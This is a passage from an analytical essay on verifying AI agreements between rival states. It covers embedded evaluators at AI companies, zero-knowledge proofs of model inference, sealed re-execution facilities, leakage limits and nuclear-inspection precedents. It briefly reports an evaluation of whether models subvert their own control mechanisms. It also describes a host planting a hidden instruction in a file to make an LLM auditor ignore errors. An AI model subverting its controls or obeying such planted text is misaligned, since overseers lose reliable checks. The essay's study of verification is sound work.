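Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that the agreement doesn't depend on inspectors promising to ignore what they happen to learn. The host should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A technical body would test how much information leaked after repeated queries or when someone combined the results with other data. Daley says that whether this would work against a state is conjecture, and hopes only to slow the spiral. Cryptographers can prove some narrow claims without disclosing the underlying data, but no monitoring system can control what a rival's spies learn elsewhere.

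He is referring to the monitoring of computing power. With a model, the evidence may be hard to separate from the secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites a person familiar with past evaluations who said that what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

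### What AI companies agreed to open in 2026

Those arguments became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when leading companies promised to let outsiders work inside them. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators. Six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

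On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

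OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The projects are short. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

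Critics say this falls short of the September pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge.

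The companies have also bargained over what evaluators may publish. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because a finding of "no problem" means little to readers who don't know what the evaluators could not see.

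Legal duties bind companies more firmly than pledges do. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations of the models, with access to source code if necessary. It can fine companies that refuse. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 also address outside checks.

### Why this would not reassure a rival state

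Suppose China wanted to know whether an American company was keeping the agreement on M and N. The embedded evaluators could not answer that, because they are studying how models behave and how well safeguards work, not whether the company still has M or runs only N. The company also chose the evaluators and can redact confidential material, and a reader in Beijing could not tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or concealed a violation.

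Even a perfectly honest evaluator would not solve this problem. China would have little reason to trust an American organisation working under American law on a matter of American security. Evaluators also see only the company that invited them, so they would not see a secret government project. American companies' promises also give the United States no assurance about models in China.

The Commission's powers come closest to a foreign inspection, since they let officials in Brussels examine models that American companies built. Companies comply mainly to keep access to the European market, and a company could keep a model out of Europe. The AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which a rival state would worry about most.

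Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that would learn the secrets and tell the other state only whether the host was complying. Both governments would have to believe it was impartial and competent. The IAEA has this role for civil nuclear material, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

### Could insiders expose cheating?

Private ownership may also make cheating harder to hide, because several companies compete to build the best models, their staff move between them, and a rival would have a strong reason to report a violation. By contrast, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, was a closed system. It had over 50,000 workers, according to Wasil and colleagues, yet it stayed secret from its start in 1973 until a defector reached Britain in 1989.

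Insiders and dissidents have revealed other programmes that inspectors missed. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law revealed parts of Iraq's nuclear and biological programmes.

The more people who know about a violation, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, it is about 18%. An undeclared training run might involve a large team, but a few people could keep a copy of M on a single server.

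Employers can also make people less willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

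One state is also likely to leak more than the other. Coe and Vaynman point out that a free press already reveals much about a country, while a government that controls its press has more to hide and more to fear from inspectors. China could probably learn much about an American violation from newspapers and former employees. The United States could not count on learning as much about a Chinese violation, so it would need inspections more, and China would have more reason to refuse them.

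## Can a developer prove a claim about a model without showing the model?

If an inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, the host would have much less reason to keep inspectors out. Physicists have spent years trying to design such an inspection for nuclear warheads. Their method, which carries over well to AI, is to decide which single fact the inspector needs and then design a measurement that reveals only that fact.

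Removing secrets from a full measurement is much harder than never recording them. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a neutron spectrum holds so much data that it is difficult to prove none of it is sensitive, so their circuit never records one.

### Comparing two warheads without recording either

The best-known design of this kind is in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published in 2014. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces the inspector that a statement is true, in this case that an item matches the reference warhead, and reveals nothing else.

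The host places the item in a beam of neutrons with an array of detectors behind it. Recording how many neutrons reached each detector would produce something like an X-ray image, so the host secretly loads the detectors with counts before the inspection. To use invented numbers, if about 300 neutrons reach one detector when the reference warhead is in the beam, the host loads that detector with about 700 counts so that it ends at about 1,000. A detector that will receive 450 neutrons starts with 550. If the item matches the reference, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the inspector sees no image.

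Neutron counts vary randomly, by roughly the square root of the expected number, and this variation could reveal the secret. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts every time, the total would vary by about 17, the square root of 300, and an inspector who saw many totals could infer the 300. The host therefore makes the loaded counts vary in the same random way. The totals then vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, at every position and for every warhead design.

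A fake that let through 400 neutrons at the first position would produce a total of 1,100, which is too high by about three times the normal variation. A dishonest host could hide this by loading 600 counts instead of 700. The inspector therefore chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference and which goes behind the item. A set rigged for the fake has an even chance of ending up behind the reference, where it would read 900. A host that tried the trick in five separate rounds would have about a 3% chance of never being caught.

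The design protects the host's secrets only when the item matches the reference. If it doesn't match, the high and low totals form a rough picture of the differences, so even an honest host has to position its warhead carefully.

Kowitt and colleagues put a foil of undisclosed thickness in their beam, and it serves a similar purpose to the secret counts. They also cite a study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on such methods with a zero-knowledge procedure based on deep learning, so more than one side is interested in the idea.

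### What is easier with a model

Comparing two files by their hashes is much simpler than authenticating a warhead. Repeating a computation is also easier than repeating a neutron measurement, since it wears nothing out and needs no beam or warhead.

The largest advantage of AI verification over warhead authentication is that an inspector who holds hashes of the host's logs can check records of past activity. The hashes act as commitments, because the host cannot rewrite a record without changing its hash.

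A plain hash does not always keep a record secret. If a record shows only whether a training job ran on a certain day, the inspector could hash both possible versions and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

With these commitments in place, the host can show that a particular reply came from N either by proving it mathematically or by letting a sealed facility run N again.

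### Proving that a reply came from N

In March, when N passes its test, the host commits to N's weights. In June, the inspector picks a request and the reply the host gave to it. The host must prove that it knows weights that match the March commitment and produce that reply from that request. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this verifiable inference.

A developer can prove a claim about a model without showing the model because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices A and B takes a trillion multiplications by the standard method. To check a claimed result C, someone can pick a list r of 10,000 large random numbers and compare C × r with A × (B × r). This takes 300 million multiplications, and if even one entry of C is wrong, the two results will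 almost certainly differ.

An inspector who did this directly would have to see the weights in A and B. Proof systems for language models use a related technique called sumcheck and add random masks so the inspector can check the equations without learning the numbers in them.

Some of a model's operations, such as softmax, suit this technique badly. Softmax sets how much attention the model gives each earlier token, and it works on a grid of scores for every pair of tokens. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with between one and two billion parameters.

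Published proving times vary widely. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a model's outputs, collects figures for two older systems, a compiler by Chen and colleagues and the specialised system zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives another figure for zkLLM. The rows below do not all cover the same amount of work, so they are a better guide to roughly how long proving takes than to how quickly it is improving.

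| System | Parameters | What the host proves | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' compiler | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds | *DiFR* |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | The operations it covers, for 512 tokens | 16 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
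| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The operations it covers, for 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 13 trillion operations to process 512 tokens, which a modern AI chip can do in less than a tenth of a second. Proving the result therefore takes more than a thousand times as long as computing it. Checking the proof is quick. For the 7-billion-parameter model, zkLLM's proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to verify.

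N might be far larger than any of these models. In the zkLLMPoT experiments, the proof for a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long. If that trend continued, a proof for a model of 1.05 trillion parameters would take about 16 minutes. If the time instead grew in proportion to the model's size, the proof would take nearly three hours. Neither estimate is reliable, because a model of that size is far outside the tested range.

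Long replies used to be a separate obstacle. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take 18 days, assuming a new proof for every token. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, recent systems prove a whole reply at once.

The host can also save time by dividing the work. In *NanoZK* (2026), the host runs the model normally, hashes the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, and then proves each layer separately. With enough machines, it waits only for the slowest proof. However, the inspector receives a hash for every boundary between layers and can count them to learn how many layers N has.

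Under the procedure in *IMMACULATE* (2026), the host also needs to prove only a selection of its replies. The host publishes a hash of the model. With each reply, it sends another hash that commits the host to the random number and intermediate results it used. It produces a proof only if an auditor later asks about that reply.

Suppose proving a reply takes 2,000 times as much computation as generating it. A host that proves one reply in 200,000 adds about 1% to its computation, and at a million requests a day it produces five proofs a day. If the host secretly uses another model for 1% of requests, the inspector needs about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. At five a day, those checks take two months.

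Faster methods exist, but they can give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* mainly proposes committing to all the intermediate numbers in a run and opening only a random path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12. But the client does not have the weights, so the 3.4-megabyte proof has to include the ones along the path. Revealing those weights may be acceptable when a customer is checking a published model, but between rival states, a few hundred thousand such proofs could expose a large part of N.

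Rounding is another difficulty. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. The host therefore usually proves a statement about a rounded version of N. The two versions should nearly always agree, but the parties would have to decide what to do when they do not.

### Proving more than a single reply

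Zero-knowledge proofs can also support claims about how a model was trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that prove each training step used the data and weights the host had committed to, then combine the steps into one certificate for the whole run. Fine-tuning with an adapter is the easiest case because the large original model stays fixed. Other proofs certify a single property of the training, such as whether the host added as much privacy-protecting noise as it had promised.

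A proof of this kind might also rule out backdoors that depend on the trainer's choice of random numbers. The host would still have to show that it deployed the weights from the proven run without training them further.

A proof could cover N's test result too. The inspector supplies the questions, and the host proves that the committed weights scored below the agreed level without revealing N's answers. If N writes 2,000 tokens on each of 500 questions, the proof must cover a million tokens. At the speed *zkLLMPoT* reports for its 13-billion-parameter model, one prover would need about three days, and probably longer because attention takes more computation as replies get longer. If N used tools, the proof would also have to cover the harness. The proof would establish only the score, and the test might not have revealed everything N can do.

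### Running a sample again in a sealed facility

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback to use once they mature. Its preferred method is to rerun a random sample of N's past work inside a facility that can send out only an agreed result.

Devices on the network cables first record the traffic and give the inspector hashes of it. A hash does not show what kind of data it covers, so the host also supplies a manifest. An entry might label the hashes from a given period as covering N's reply to a particular request. The inspector does not have to trust the manifest, because the facility can compare it with the recorded data.

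The inspector must then choose which records to examine, but only after the host has committed to them. Otherwise, the host could alter the records it expected the inspector to choose. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks of computers with different owners, generates the random choice only after everyone has posted their commitments. Two states could make a similar random choice by each contributing a secret random number and combining the two, so that neither could control the result.

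For each chosen record, the host brings the request, the reply, the seed and N's weights into the facility. The equipment checks each item against its hash, runs N on the request, and compares N's reply with the recorded one. The inspector learns whether the two replies agree. Afterwards the parties wipe the equipment's memory.

A host that chose its own seeds could also cheat by trying one after another until N happened to give the same short answer as a forbidden model. This would be hopeless for a reply of several hundred words, but for a yes or a no it might take two or three attempts. The inspector can prevent it by supplying part of each seed in advance.

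Re-execution takes much less computation than proof. It needs at most about as much as the original run, and usually less, because chips can process a finished reply all at once instead of one token at a time. Checking one reply in a thousand would add about 0.1% to the host's computation. If the host handles a million requests a day, the inspector would finish its 300 checks in about seven hours.

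The facility can also answer questions that involve the meaning of the text. The *System overview* draft describes an approved model doing forbidden work as the hardest violation to detect. Proving that a reply came from N would not reveal this violation, but software inside the facility could read the request and report only whether its purpose was permitted. However, the host would have to trust equipment instead of mathematics to keep its secrets.

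### Allowing for differences between chips

Re-execution does not always reproduce a reply exactly, even when the host is honest. Chips round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, the sum rounds back to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling.

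These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. This left about 2% of tokens in doubt in the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues. An inspector who demanded a perfect match would therefore reject many genuine replies.

The inspector can instead set a tolerance. If 2% of tokens normally differ, a sample of 1,000 tokens should contain about 20 differences, give or take four or five. A substitute model that differed from N on 5% of tokens would produce about 50, far more than chance would explain. One that differed on 3% would produce about 30, which is suspicious but not conclusive. With 10,000 tokens, the expected counts would be 200 and 300, a gap too large for chance to explain. This calculation treats the differences as independent, so a real test would need a wider margin.

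Once two runs choose different tokens, all later tokens may differ too. The facility avoids this by giving N the recorded reply up to each point and checking only the next token.

VeriLLM compares the model's activations instead and allows for harmless rounding differences. It is designed to catch operators who remove layers, round the weights, cut replies short or reuse old results. The parties could also fix the order of every addition, which would allow exact matching but might slow N down.

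Tolerances produce false alarms. In the *System overview* draft, an inspector would screen millions of workloads a day, and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would mean 100 alarms for every million checks. Most of these alarms would need a second, automatic check, because two governments could not investigate a hundred suspected violations every day.

### When the check needs an outside judgement

Both methods rely on a computer to decide whether N passed, which is not enough for some tests. If N writes instructions for a cyberattack, an expert may have to judge whether they are dangerous, or somebody may have to try them on a test network.

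In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study checks that rely on an outside source of answers, which they call an oracle, such as a physician assessing medical records or a laboratory testing a drug whose structure is a trade secret. They prove that no zero-knowledge method can work for every such check, even if both sides may compute for much longer than the check takes. The result holds even for a weaker form of secrecy, in which the inspector may learn part of the secret but must not be able to recover all of it.

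The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones that only the oracle can read. Each row has a label, and anyone who knows the label can ask the oracle for the entries in that row. The host claims to know the label of a row that contains only zeros. If the table has 20 columns and about a million rows, one for each 20-digit binary label, each row has about a one-in-a-million chance of being all zeros. Roughly 37% of such tables have no all-zero row.

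Now suppose that the table has no such row and a dishonest host picks a label at random. It pretends that the oracle returned zeros for that row and otherwise follows the procedure. The inspector receives the same messages as it would from an honest host whose row did contain zeros. The inspector can detect the difference only by looking up the row, which requires knowing its label, and the label is the secret. Any procedure that reliably detects the cheating therefore also reveals an honest host's secret.

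Chiesa and colleagues extend the result to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers have proposed debate as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater together are in the same position as a single inspector, and the original proof applies.

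This theorem is about methods that work for every possible check, so other methods may still work for particular checks. Privacy is still possible when the whole audit is an ordinary computation. Chiesa and colleagues cite ZkAudit, which verifies computations on private models and training data, and OATH, which certifies that a model's decisions are fair.

The neutron comparison also relies on an outside experiment, yet it hides the design of a genuine warhead. The theorem does not seem to apply here because the inspector can watch a measurement of a closed container without knowing what is inside, whereas the theorem assumes that whoever asks the oracle has to write out the question.

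Chiesa and colleagues also show how to restore secrecy for every check of this kind, provided the oracle digitally signs each question and answer. An expert would read each of N's answers, judge whether it was dangerous, and sign the answer together with the verdict. The host would keep the signed answers and verdicts secret and give the inspector a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature for every answer in the test and that the verdicts add up to a pass. The inspector could check this proof quickly without seeing the answers or consulting the expert. The only cryptographic assumption is that secure hash functions exist.

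This moves the trust to the expert, who sees everything the host submits and must sign only genuine verdicts. If the host obtained the expert's signing key, it could write its own verdicts. The theorem also assumes that the oracle is a fixed function, but real experts disagree, so a host might submit the same answer to several of them and keep the most favourable verdict. The agreement would need to prevent this, for example by having one registry assign each answer to one expert.

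In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tries replacing the expert with a language model that runs inside protected hardware. The host gives this auditor access to private files, and the inspector asks it questions. The auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A signed chain of hashes ties its answers to the files it read. Chiesa and colleagues cite this work as an example of trusted hardware that could act as a signer.

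Rowstron tested the system on the software behind 21 published computer science papers. He treated the code as private and asked whether it had five properties that the papers described. As a control, he also gave the auditor the wrong code, and he reports that the auditor could tell it from the right code. But checking that a program matches a published paper is much easier than judging whether N is dangerous.

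A dishonest host could also mislead the auditor by hiding an instruction in a file that tells the auditor's model to ignore errors. Rowstron does not think this can be prevented without harming the audit, because the model has to read the files. The chain of hashes would preserve evidence of the trick, but the host keeps the full record, so the inspector may never see that evidence. In one version of the system, the auditor sends material to an outside company's model, which a state would be unlikely to accept.

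### Trusting the reference

A perfect comparison is useful only if the reference is right. If the reference warhead is a dummy, an identical dummy will pass, so it matters where the inspector obtained the reference.

A model's reference cannot be a dummy in the same way, because the agreement can define N as whichever weights were tested. The inspector still has to know that the commitment covers those weights. The simplest solution is to compute the commitment from the same file, on the same equipment, during the test. The host may need two commitments, because ordinary hashes are slow inside zero-knowledge proofs. *NanoZK* keeps them out of its layer proofs for this reason. The same equipment could compute both commitments.

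The harder problem is showing that the host uses only the committed weights. A proof or a re-execution covers only the replies it checks, so the host could answer the public with the committed model and run an unapproved one for its own analysts.

VeriLLM reduces this risk by making test requests look the same as ordinary ones, so an operator cannot behave well only when someone is checking. An inspector could do the same by posing as a customer of N, but could not pose as an analyst in the host's intelligence service. To check requests made there, the inspector would need records of all the traffic in every data centre that could run a model.

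Most of the uncertainty in authenticating a warhead comes from choosing the reference, before the comparison is made. Once an item has passed, a seal can show that it is still the same item. A model's reference is easy to establish, but the host can load another model as soon as the check is over, so most of the uncertainty comes after the comparison.

### How much do many small answers reveal?

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so k answers reveal at most k bits. A model of 1.05 terabytes contains 8.4 trillion bits. Even if the inspector received a million answers a day and each revealed a full bit of the weights, recovering the model would take 23,000 years.

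Most answers reveal much less than one bit. If the inspector is already 99% sure that a check will pass, the result reveals only about 0.08 bits on average. Stealing the weights through the agreed answers is therefore not a serious concern.

But some valuable secrets are very short. An inspector who could choose the questions freely would need only nine yes-or-no answers to learn which day of the year a training run began, because nine answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. If a training method has twelve important settings with ten plausible values each, 40 answers are enough to identify the combination used from a trillion possibilities.

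Rowstron also suggests forty questions as the limit for a session. He calculates that, with four possible answers to each question, a session can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct weights or a 256-bit encryption key. This is correct for one session, but an inspector who asked for one bit of the key per question would have all of it after seven sessions, so the limit has to apply across sessions. The agreement should also fix the questions in advance, because asking "Is the first digit of this setting a 1?" even once is spying, whereas "Does this reply match N's?" is harmless even if asked a thousand times.

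The inspector can learn things from the procedure as well as from the answers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the replies of commercial models, lists what remains visible despite its zero-knowledge proofs, including when the company updates its model, an upper limit on the model's size, when the service is down, and how many tokens of hidden reasoning the model used. The design conceals the total number of requests, how the company groups them, and which machine handles each one.

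Some of this is unavoidable, because the inspector has to know when N changes in order to require a new test. The parties could reduce the rest by combining results. If the inspector received one answer a month, stating whether all 30,000 checks had passed, it would learn at most one bit instead of 30,000, but it might learn of a violation a month late.

Accurate answers do not prevent this gradual leakage. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) identifies conditions under which a debate remains almost as accurate as before but discloses secrets at least in proportion to its length, until little is left to reveal. Debates that stop early can also leak information, and so could an inspection in which the host refused certain challenges, because the inspector would learn which records the host wanted to protect. The paper suggests limiting the length of exchanges, access to transcripts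 or the precision of reports, but each limit could make the check less accurate.

Researchers have only begun to measure leakage in AI verification. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced it in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show a whole inspection system could protect secrets from a hostile state.

These details affect how a state should interpret a refusal. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, a forum post, gives the example of a cloud provider that claims not to train AI on its customers' data. A machine could examine the training data and report only whether the claim was true, so a provider that refused to use it would have no legitimate excuse. Treating refusal as a sign of guilt is reasonable for a narrow question, such as whether a reply came from N, if the host has good reason to trust the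 machine. It would be much less reasonable if the host refused to answer 40 questions of the inspector's choice about how it trained N.

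## Can two rivals rely on the same inspection equipment?

The host can produce a zero-knowledge proof about N on its own computers, and the inspector can check it on a separate computer. Almost every other check needs a machine that handles the host's secrets and reports to the inspector. The inspector fears that this machine will give false results, and the host fears that it will leak the secrets.

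Each side would like to examine the equipment in private, but whoever has it alone last could alter it. A presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory sums up the problem as "Who gets it last?" Buying a commercial detector doesn't avoid this, because if the host orders it and stores it until the inspectors arrive, the inspectors have to treat it as the host's own equipment.

### Joint design and random choice

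One side has usually controlled the equipment. The IAEA designs and builds its own instruments for civil nuclear plants, then lets the host check that they are safe. In some later American systems for attribute checks, the host built the equipment and the inspector had only a limited chance to examine it.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that the two sides design the machine together. Neither side may include a "black box", a part or procedure that the other does not fully understand. The two sides want mostly the same things from the design: simple parts, few functions, and documents detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy. The machine should also hold no secrets when switched off.

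The host then certifies several identical copies of the equipment. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The host is therefore the last to examine the chosen copy privately before it measures the warhead, but the inspector can privately examine an identical one.

Suppose the host has ten copies and secretly rigs five. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles an honest one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. No other number of rigged copies gives the host better odds. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. This assumes that dismantling a rigged copy would reveal the tampering and that nobody can reach the chosen copy before the inspection.

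Testing the chosen copy on site is harder. A realistic test needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which the host would own and keep in its building. An electronic pulse generator could imitate a detector's signals, but it wouldn't test the detector itself. Under New START, inspectors mostly confirmed that their neutron detectors responded to a small calibration source.

MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that little experience supports their procedure. The AVNG project, which involved Russian and American weapons laboratories, had only partly demonstrated joint development. MacArthur and colleagues add that people often invoke random selection without understanding its practical difficulties. They also assume that both sides want the agreement to work, which is reasonable while engineers are designing a detector but less so once one side has decided to cheat.

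### Simpler machines

Another way to make a device trustworthy is to leave less room for tampering. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a detector built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Its age also helps, because nobody designing a home computer chip in 1975 had a reason to plant a backdoor for a future warhead inspection. A forged 6502 made today could still contain one, so the parties would want old chips with a known history.

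Other physicists have tried to keep electronics away from the secret altogether. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* describes detectors filled with tiny droplets of liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposes a physical equivalent of a hash that conceals a warhead's structure without electronics or software.

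That paper also appears to be the source of a strong claim about electronics. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* quotes "one review" as saying that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The work by Kemp and colleagues is a ten-year-old research paper rather than a review, and the claim supports its case for avoiding electronics, so the claim should carry less weight than a survey of the whole field would.

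*Hardware Security at the Limit*, a talk abstract, says that almost thirty years of work on information barriers had produced several prototypes but no viable system that was widely accepted. Engineers know how to build a detector that gives the right answer, but they have had much less success building one that a rival would accept.

### Tachonia inspects Avalonia

The United States and Britain have tested parts of this process with each other. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) describes 15 years of joint work in which the two countries could measure real warheads, because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified nuclear information. If an experimental information barrier failed, it would reveal secrets only to a country already entitled to receive them.

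Even so, the visits were tense. In a 2002 exercise at Burghfield, the British site that assembles and dismantles warheads, minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust, but the teams later began to talk constructively and reached compromises.

A longer exercise followed in 2010 and 2011. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how Britain played Avalonia, a country dismantling a warhead, and the United States played Tachonia, the country checking the dismantlement. The two teams negotiated over the measuring equipment, the seals and other tracking devices, and the procedures for using them. At the end of the exercise, Tachonian inspectors visited Avalonia and followed a simulated nuclear object through dismantlement.

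The inspectors and hosts disagreed over who had a say in equipment authentication. According to passages from Hauck and Russell's review in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors did not expect to explain why they wanted a certain test or had rejected a device. The hosts expected an equal part in those decisions, because a badly run test could lead to a false finding that they had broken the treaty. The inspectors found the hosts' questions "intrusive and controlling". When the inspectors refused to answer, the hosts began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate.

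Both positions were reasonable. Explaining every test helps a dishonest host prepare for it, but without an explanation the host cannot tell whether a rejection was fair. The participants were close allies playing roles, and the result would not lead to a real accusation. Rivals would probably lose confidence faster, although they could avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand who must justify a rejection and to whom.

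The exercise also had more encouraging results. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) concludes that the arrangement for monitoring a dismantlement area inside the host's building was effective, though the individual technologies needed more work. The National Nuclear Security Administration concludes from the wider programme that monitoring warheads is technically feasible but that difficult legal, classification and access problems remain.

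### Why a data centre is harder

A device that monitors a data centre has to process far more than a neutron detector does. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider a cluster of 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens a second. With the packaging that commercial services add to each token, this is about 40 gigabytes a second. The plutonium warhead in Fetter and colleagues' calculations emits 400,000 neutrons a second. Even a detector that caught every neutron would register only one event for every 500 tokens leaving the cluster.

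A 6502 could not keep up with that traffic, let alone run N again. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, has about 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as a 6502. An inspector can't examine them all, and even a close examination might miss tampering. A chip factory controls how each transistor behaves by adding tiny traces of impurities to the silicon. The *System overview* draft cites research showing that a saboteur could plant a backdoor just by changing those impurities. The altered chip would have no extra parts, and the change would be very hard to see even with an electron microscope.

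The nuclear method of random choice is weaker for AI chips. The inspector can take a randomly chosen chip home, but dismantling it may not reveal whether somebody rigged it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Commercial processors offer an apparent shortcut, the secure enclave, which is a protected area that is supposed to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Rowstron's auditor ran inside hardware of this kind.

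In 2025 and 2026, however, security researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat leading commercial enclaves. Some of the attacks needed only cheap equipment connected between the processor and its memory. Manufacturers generally design enclaves to resist malicious software and do not promise protection against physical tampering. That may be acceptable to a customer renting a server from a reputable company, but it is a much bigger problem in a treaty, because the host being inspected owns the building and could tamper with the servers. The inspector would also have to trust the manufacturer, which might be from the host's country.

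### Should the check be inside the chip?

Some researchers still want to build verification into AI chips, with better protection than today's enclaves have. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes an early version. In his scheme, each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is training, and the host keeps a record of its training runs. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips and check them against the declared runs. The host has to explain any hash that doesn't match.

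In a 2025 series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie, Aarne and others go further by proposing a separate processor that sits beside the AI chip, checks what the chip is doing, and can enforce agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering. Other proposals would monitor the traffic between a chip and its memory.

Putting the monitor on the chip is attractive because it gives direct access to the computation. A device on a network cable can monitor only what enters and leaves, so the host might run a forbidden job and send out a short result undetected. A monitor on the chip could detect the job itself, and it would stay with the chip if the host moved the chip to another building.

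But this approach requires both sides to trust an unusually complex object. China would have to believe that an American-designed chip contained no secret way to spy on or disable its data centres, and the United States would have to believe the same of a Chinese chip. New features also take years to reach the market, and the chips already in use would lack them. The *System overview* draft therefore recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust.

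Baker and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, which include security features in chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and arrangements that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. A rigged chip would then have to get past several other checks. They caution that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined attackers.

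### Letting each side check the other's device

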